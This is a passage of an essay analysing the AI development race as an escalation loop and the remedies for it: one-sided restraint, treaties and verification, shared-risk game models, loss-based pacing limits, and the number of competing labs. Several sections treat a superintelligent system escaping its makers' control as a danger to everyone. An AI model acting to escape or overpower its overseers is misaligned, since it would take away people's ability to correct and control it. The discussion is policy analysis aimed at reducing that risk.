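| Success to the successful | Speeds up, using the customers and money the rival has lost | Widens faster and faster |

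The test can mislead if the labs believe the race has a finish line. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares AI development to a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities gets most of the rewards. A lab that believes this may not slow down when a rival does, even if rivalry is its only motive.

OpenAI's pause in July 2026 came close to testing whether rivals ease off when one lab slows down, because a security incident, not a competitor, caused it. Amodei dates the industry's drastic acceleration to roughly the same summer, which gives no sign that other labs eased off. But Axios reported that OpenAI paused only parts of its frontier development, and a rival would have eased off only if it expected the pause to last.

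### Several labs inside rival states

A lab with several competitors may compare itself mainly with the best of them. Suppose three labs have models that score 100, 95 and 90. If the third lab stops, the other two still have the same competitor to watch. If the leader stops, the second lab soon passes it and takes the lead. So one lab's slowdown may have little effect on the others even when they are all reacting to each other, which makes the test harder to apply. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models races among developers with unequal influence and finds that the outcome depends on the network of who competes with whom. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation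 of AI*.

The two loops are also connected, because the labs operate inside states. When American labs outdo each other, they raise the capability of the United States, and officials in Beijing may see this as a national effort even though it is mostly a fight for customers. If Chinese developers respond, American labs can cite them when lobbying Washington for lighter regulation, which would let every American lab move faster. Commercial rivalry can therefore feed a rivalry between governments even if neither set out to race.

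National law also limits how far the labs can slow down together. Constantin reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that the labs can coordinate. The US government could grant one to American companies but has no such authority over Chinese labs.

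## Ways to slow or reverse the loop, and whether they would work for AI

The loop lasts only while each side's spending frightens the other and each responds to its fear by spending more. One party can break the loop alone by ignoring its rival or making the rival less afraid. Together, the parties can agree on limits, find a goal that matters more to them than the lead, or compare themselves by a different measure. Governments can also change the number of rivals.

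### One-sided restraint

In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows suggests refusing to compete, so that a party's fear no longer drives its spending. Senge suggests making conspicuously peaceful moves, which are meant to reduce the other side's fear, and a party can take either approach without its rival's consent.

The target-ratio arithmetic shows what a side gives up by refusing to compete. Suppose A and B each want 1.2 times the other's level plus 40 units for their own purposes, so both levels grow without limit. Then A lowers its target ratio, while B still wants 1.2 times A's level plus 40.

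| A's target ratio | A settles at | B settles at | B's level relative to A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (A stops reacting) | 40 | 88 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 150 | 220 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 1.2 times |
| 0.84 | never | never | no fixed value |

A can end the race alone, but only by letting B stay at least 20 percent ahead. If A stops reacting altogether (a ratio of 0), B ends up at more than twice A's level. Partial restraint keeps A closer to B, but B can settle at a much higher level. At a ratio of 0.8, B settles 25 times as high as it does at a ratio of 0.

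All of this assumes that B's own demand stays at 40. If that demand keeps growing, B's level keeps growing whatever A does, and A has given up its position without stopping B. This is a serious problem for a frontier lab whose rivals are growing mainly to serve customers.

The Soviet Union tried this remedy in the US-Soviet arms race, Senge's main example, shortly before his book came out. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The withdrawals began in 1989. The American nuclear stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads that year to 19,000 in 1991 and 11,000 in 1994. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev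 announced similar cuts eight days later.

This looks like the loop running backwards, but other conditions also favoured restraint. The two governments had already signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Congress had been trimming the defence budget, after inflation, since the mid-1980s, and the Soviet economy could not sustain the cost of the race. American warheads fell fastest after the Soviet Union had broken up, when the United States had a much weaker rival to react to. The formal limits have not lasted. New START, the last treaty capping the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension.

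Restraint can also backfire. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security and mistake each other's defences for aggression, so a concession calms them. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand, and it sees a concession as weakness and presses on. The escalation archetype assumes a spiral. A government that follows Senge's advice and offers a concession to an expansionist rival will make things worse, and it may not find out which kind of rival it faces until afterwards.

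This disagreement now appears in the debate about pausing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. Under his plan, if China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would therefore test which of Jervis's models applies. One reason to try it comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. How much the United States would give up by pausing depends on the length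 of its lead, which Lifland thinks is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he considers necessary.

Companies can make gestures more easily. One example is Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators access, which is mainly useful for letting others verify any later promise to slow down. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without some check of this kind, outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is holding back, and the lab can easily change course. In February 2026 Anthropic itself dropped a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models when its safety measures lagged behind. Rivals may also suspect the motive. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) describes pacing as a moat, a barrier that protects the leading companies. A competitor who agrees will see Anthropic's gesture as another move in the race.

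### Negotiated limits

Meadows's other way out is to negotiate a new system with balancing loops that control the escalation. Under an agreed ceiling, each party has to slow down as its own level nears the ceiling, whatever its rival's level. This works only if others can see each party's level and crossing the ceiling carries a penalty.

Limits that begin weak must also tighten fast enough to stop capability from growing. Suppose we measure regulation by how much capability it restrains, so that both are on the same scale. Capability starts at 100 and regulation at zero, and each year capability grows by half of the gap between them. If regulation grows by a quarter of the gap, the gap widens by 25 percent a year and capability grows ever faster. If regulation also grows by half of the gap, capability rises by 50 a year forever. If regulation grows by three-quarters of the gap, capability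 levels off at 300. Starting regulation earlier would lower that final level, but it can't stop capability from growing if regulation tightens too slowly.

Legislators may have little time to agree on a limit to AI capability before labs reach it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models released since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, labs would take about one year to reach a limit that would have taken seven years at the old rate. However, loss is only one ingredient of capability, and the faster trend covers less than a year.

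Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, so a pact among AI labs to slow down could look like a cartel. This is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. A law that sets the limits would avoid the problem. His second essay outlines one, with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Six companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). These measures could make a company more careful without limiting how fast it moves. The White House also took steps that autumn to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But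 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

A treaty would also need verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the country inspected. That balance is easiest to achieve when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and has few uses in the wider economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside and nobody would yet depend on its product. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many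 sites or needed far less computing power.

They also assume that superintelligence will come from a separate state project. If it comes instead from companies that sell AI to the public, inspectors will have to examine the same businesses that a treaty was supposed to leave alone.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) ask what a limit on computing power should count. If it covers only work that improves capabilities, companies will have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development. Counting all of a company's work would remove that incentive, but then the company couldn't use computing power beyond the limit for safety. They exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, prefer to count too much rather than too little.

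*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race as a series of investment decisions and concludes that verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. One plausible reason is that effective inspections can show not only that a rival is complying but also that it is about to finish.

### A larger shared goal

Rivals may also stop racing if they come to fear the race more than each other. That fear weakens the link between a rival's lead and a party's own spending, because spending no longer looks like protection.

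Katzke and Futerman build their case for this on the assumptions of people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states understand this and care above all about their own survival rather than expansion. Under these assumptions, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers:

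- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to overwhelm every army would also threaten its makers, and it would probably have improved too quickly for them to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign ones.

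A state that takes these dangers seriously would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it first. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. They reject the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

They add that verification could be far from perfect, but one of their own examples requires a high degree of confidence. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. A treaty would have to bring the 20 percent below 10 to change that decision, which means that Washington would need to be more than 90 percent sure of China's restraint.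 Each side would need less certainty if winning the race looked more dangerous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that believed AI was powerful enough to fear would also want to get it first. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same belief gives those governments reason to expect an attack if they try to get it first. But this argument can't persuade a government that sees AI as a general economic and military asset rather than a single decisive weapon. Nor can it reassure a government facing an expansionist rival, because Katzke and Futerman assume that no expansionist state is in the race.

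Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on the choice. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, at a cost to both. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. Everything is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. For two evenly matched states, their formulas put the cost of losing control at which each state prefers to pause at:

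| Assumptions | If the rival also pauses | Whatever the rival does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30 percent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, two states that put the cost below 1.6 will race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they will pause only if they trust each other. Above 8.9, they will pause even without trust. Smaller prizes and less predictable technology make a pause easier. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

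These thresholds seem low for a disaster that could include human extinction, but officials' beliefs are what count. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and the new government safety institutes as signs that leaders are taking the risk more seriously. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

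The model also makes a moratorium look more attractive than the paper's title suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. This amounts to a careful race to superintelligence, and a ban that denied superintelligence to both sides would be less attractive. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

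### Better information and a different yardstick

*Using "Escalation" to Change the Competitive Game*, an article in The Systems Thinker, gives seven steps for escaping an escalation. Managers identify what they are competing on, name the main players, work out what seems threatened, reconsider how they measure themselves against competitors, estimate the delays, look for a larger goal, and learn to avoid escalation in future. In the article's main example, airlines kept matching each other's frequent-flyer offers, which were easy to copy and gave nobody a lasting advantage. The Scandinavian airline SAS escaped by competing on service to business travellers.

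Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety in a similar way, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The loop could then lead rivals to escalate their precautions. But SAS could leave the promotions war because its customers cared about service, whereas AI customers also want capable models. Amodei admits his strategy works best for the company in the lead, which gives a safety-minded lab a reason to stay in the capability race.

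Two parties that want only parity will race if they persistently overestimate each other, and accurate information would reduce the fear that drives them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses, although this let competitors see where the company stood. He also proposed shared limits, based partly on loss, that labs would not cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

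Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A cap on loss would push labs to compete harder on reinforcement learning, much as the cap on autonomy in the TNO simulation pushed nations to compete on numbers.

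Published loss figures are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models break words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the loss per piece. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a lab could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, as one part of a wider scheme.

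Accurate information can also speed up a race. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers who know more about a rival's progress skimp more on safety. A lab that wants a lead has a strong reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is just behind. Publishing figures is therefore safest when combined with limits.

### Fewer rivals and different resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks. In the paper's model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe harms every firm, no matter which one caused it.

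When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival and might as well try to win.

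Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has room to spend on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier when it arrives. Nobody has measured how today's labs value the prize and the catastrophe, which determines which result applies to them.

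The model also offers some support for one-sided restraint. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to being more cautious. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms, but a rival state might see the same project as a national bid for the lead.

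Merging labs would reduce the number of rivals, but it would also concentrate power, and American regulators can't merge American labs with Chinese ones. Competition also doesn't always lead to haste. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), which studies when firms release AI rather than how fast they develop it, finds that firms may rush to be first but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. They are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar.

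Governments could instead make haste more expensive for each firm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends legal liability for unsafe deployment. A company that caused human extinction would never pay damages, but according to the paper, smaller disasters come from the same failures of alignment. A company can't know in advance how bad a failure will be, so the prospect of paying for a survivable one gives it reason to prevent catastrophic ones too.
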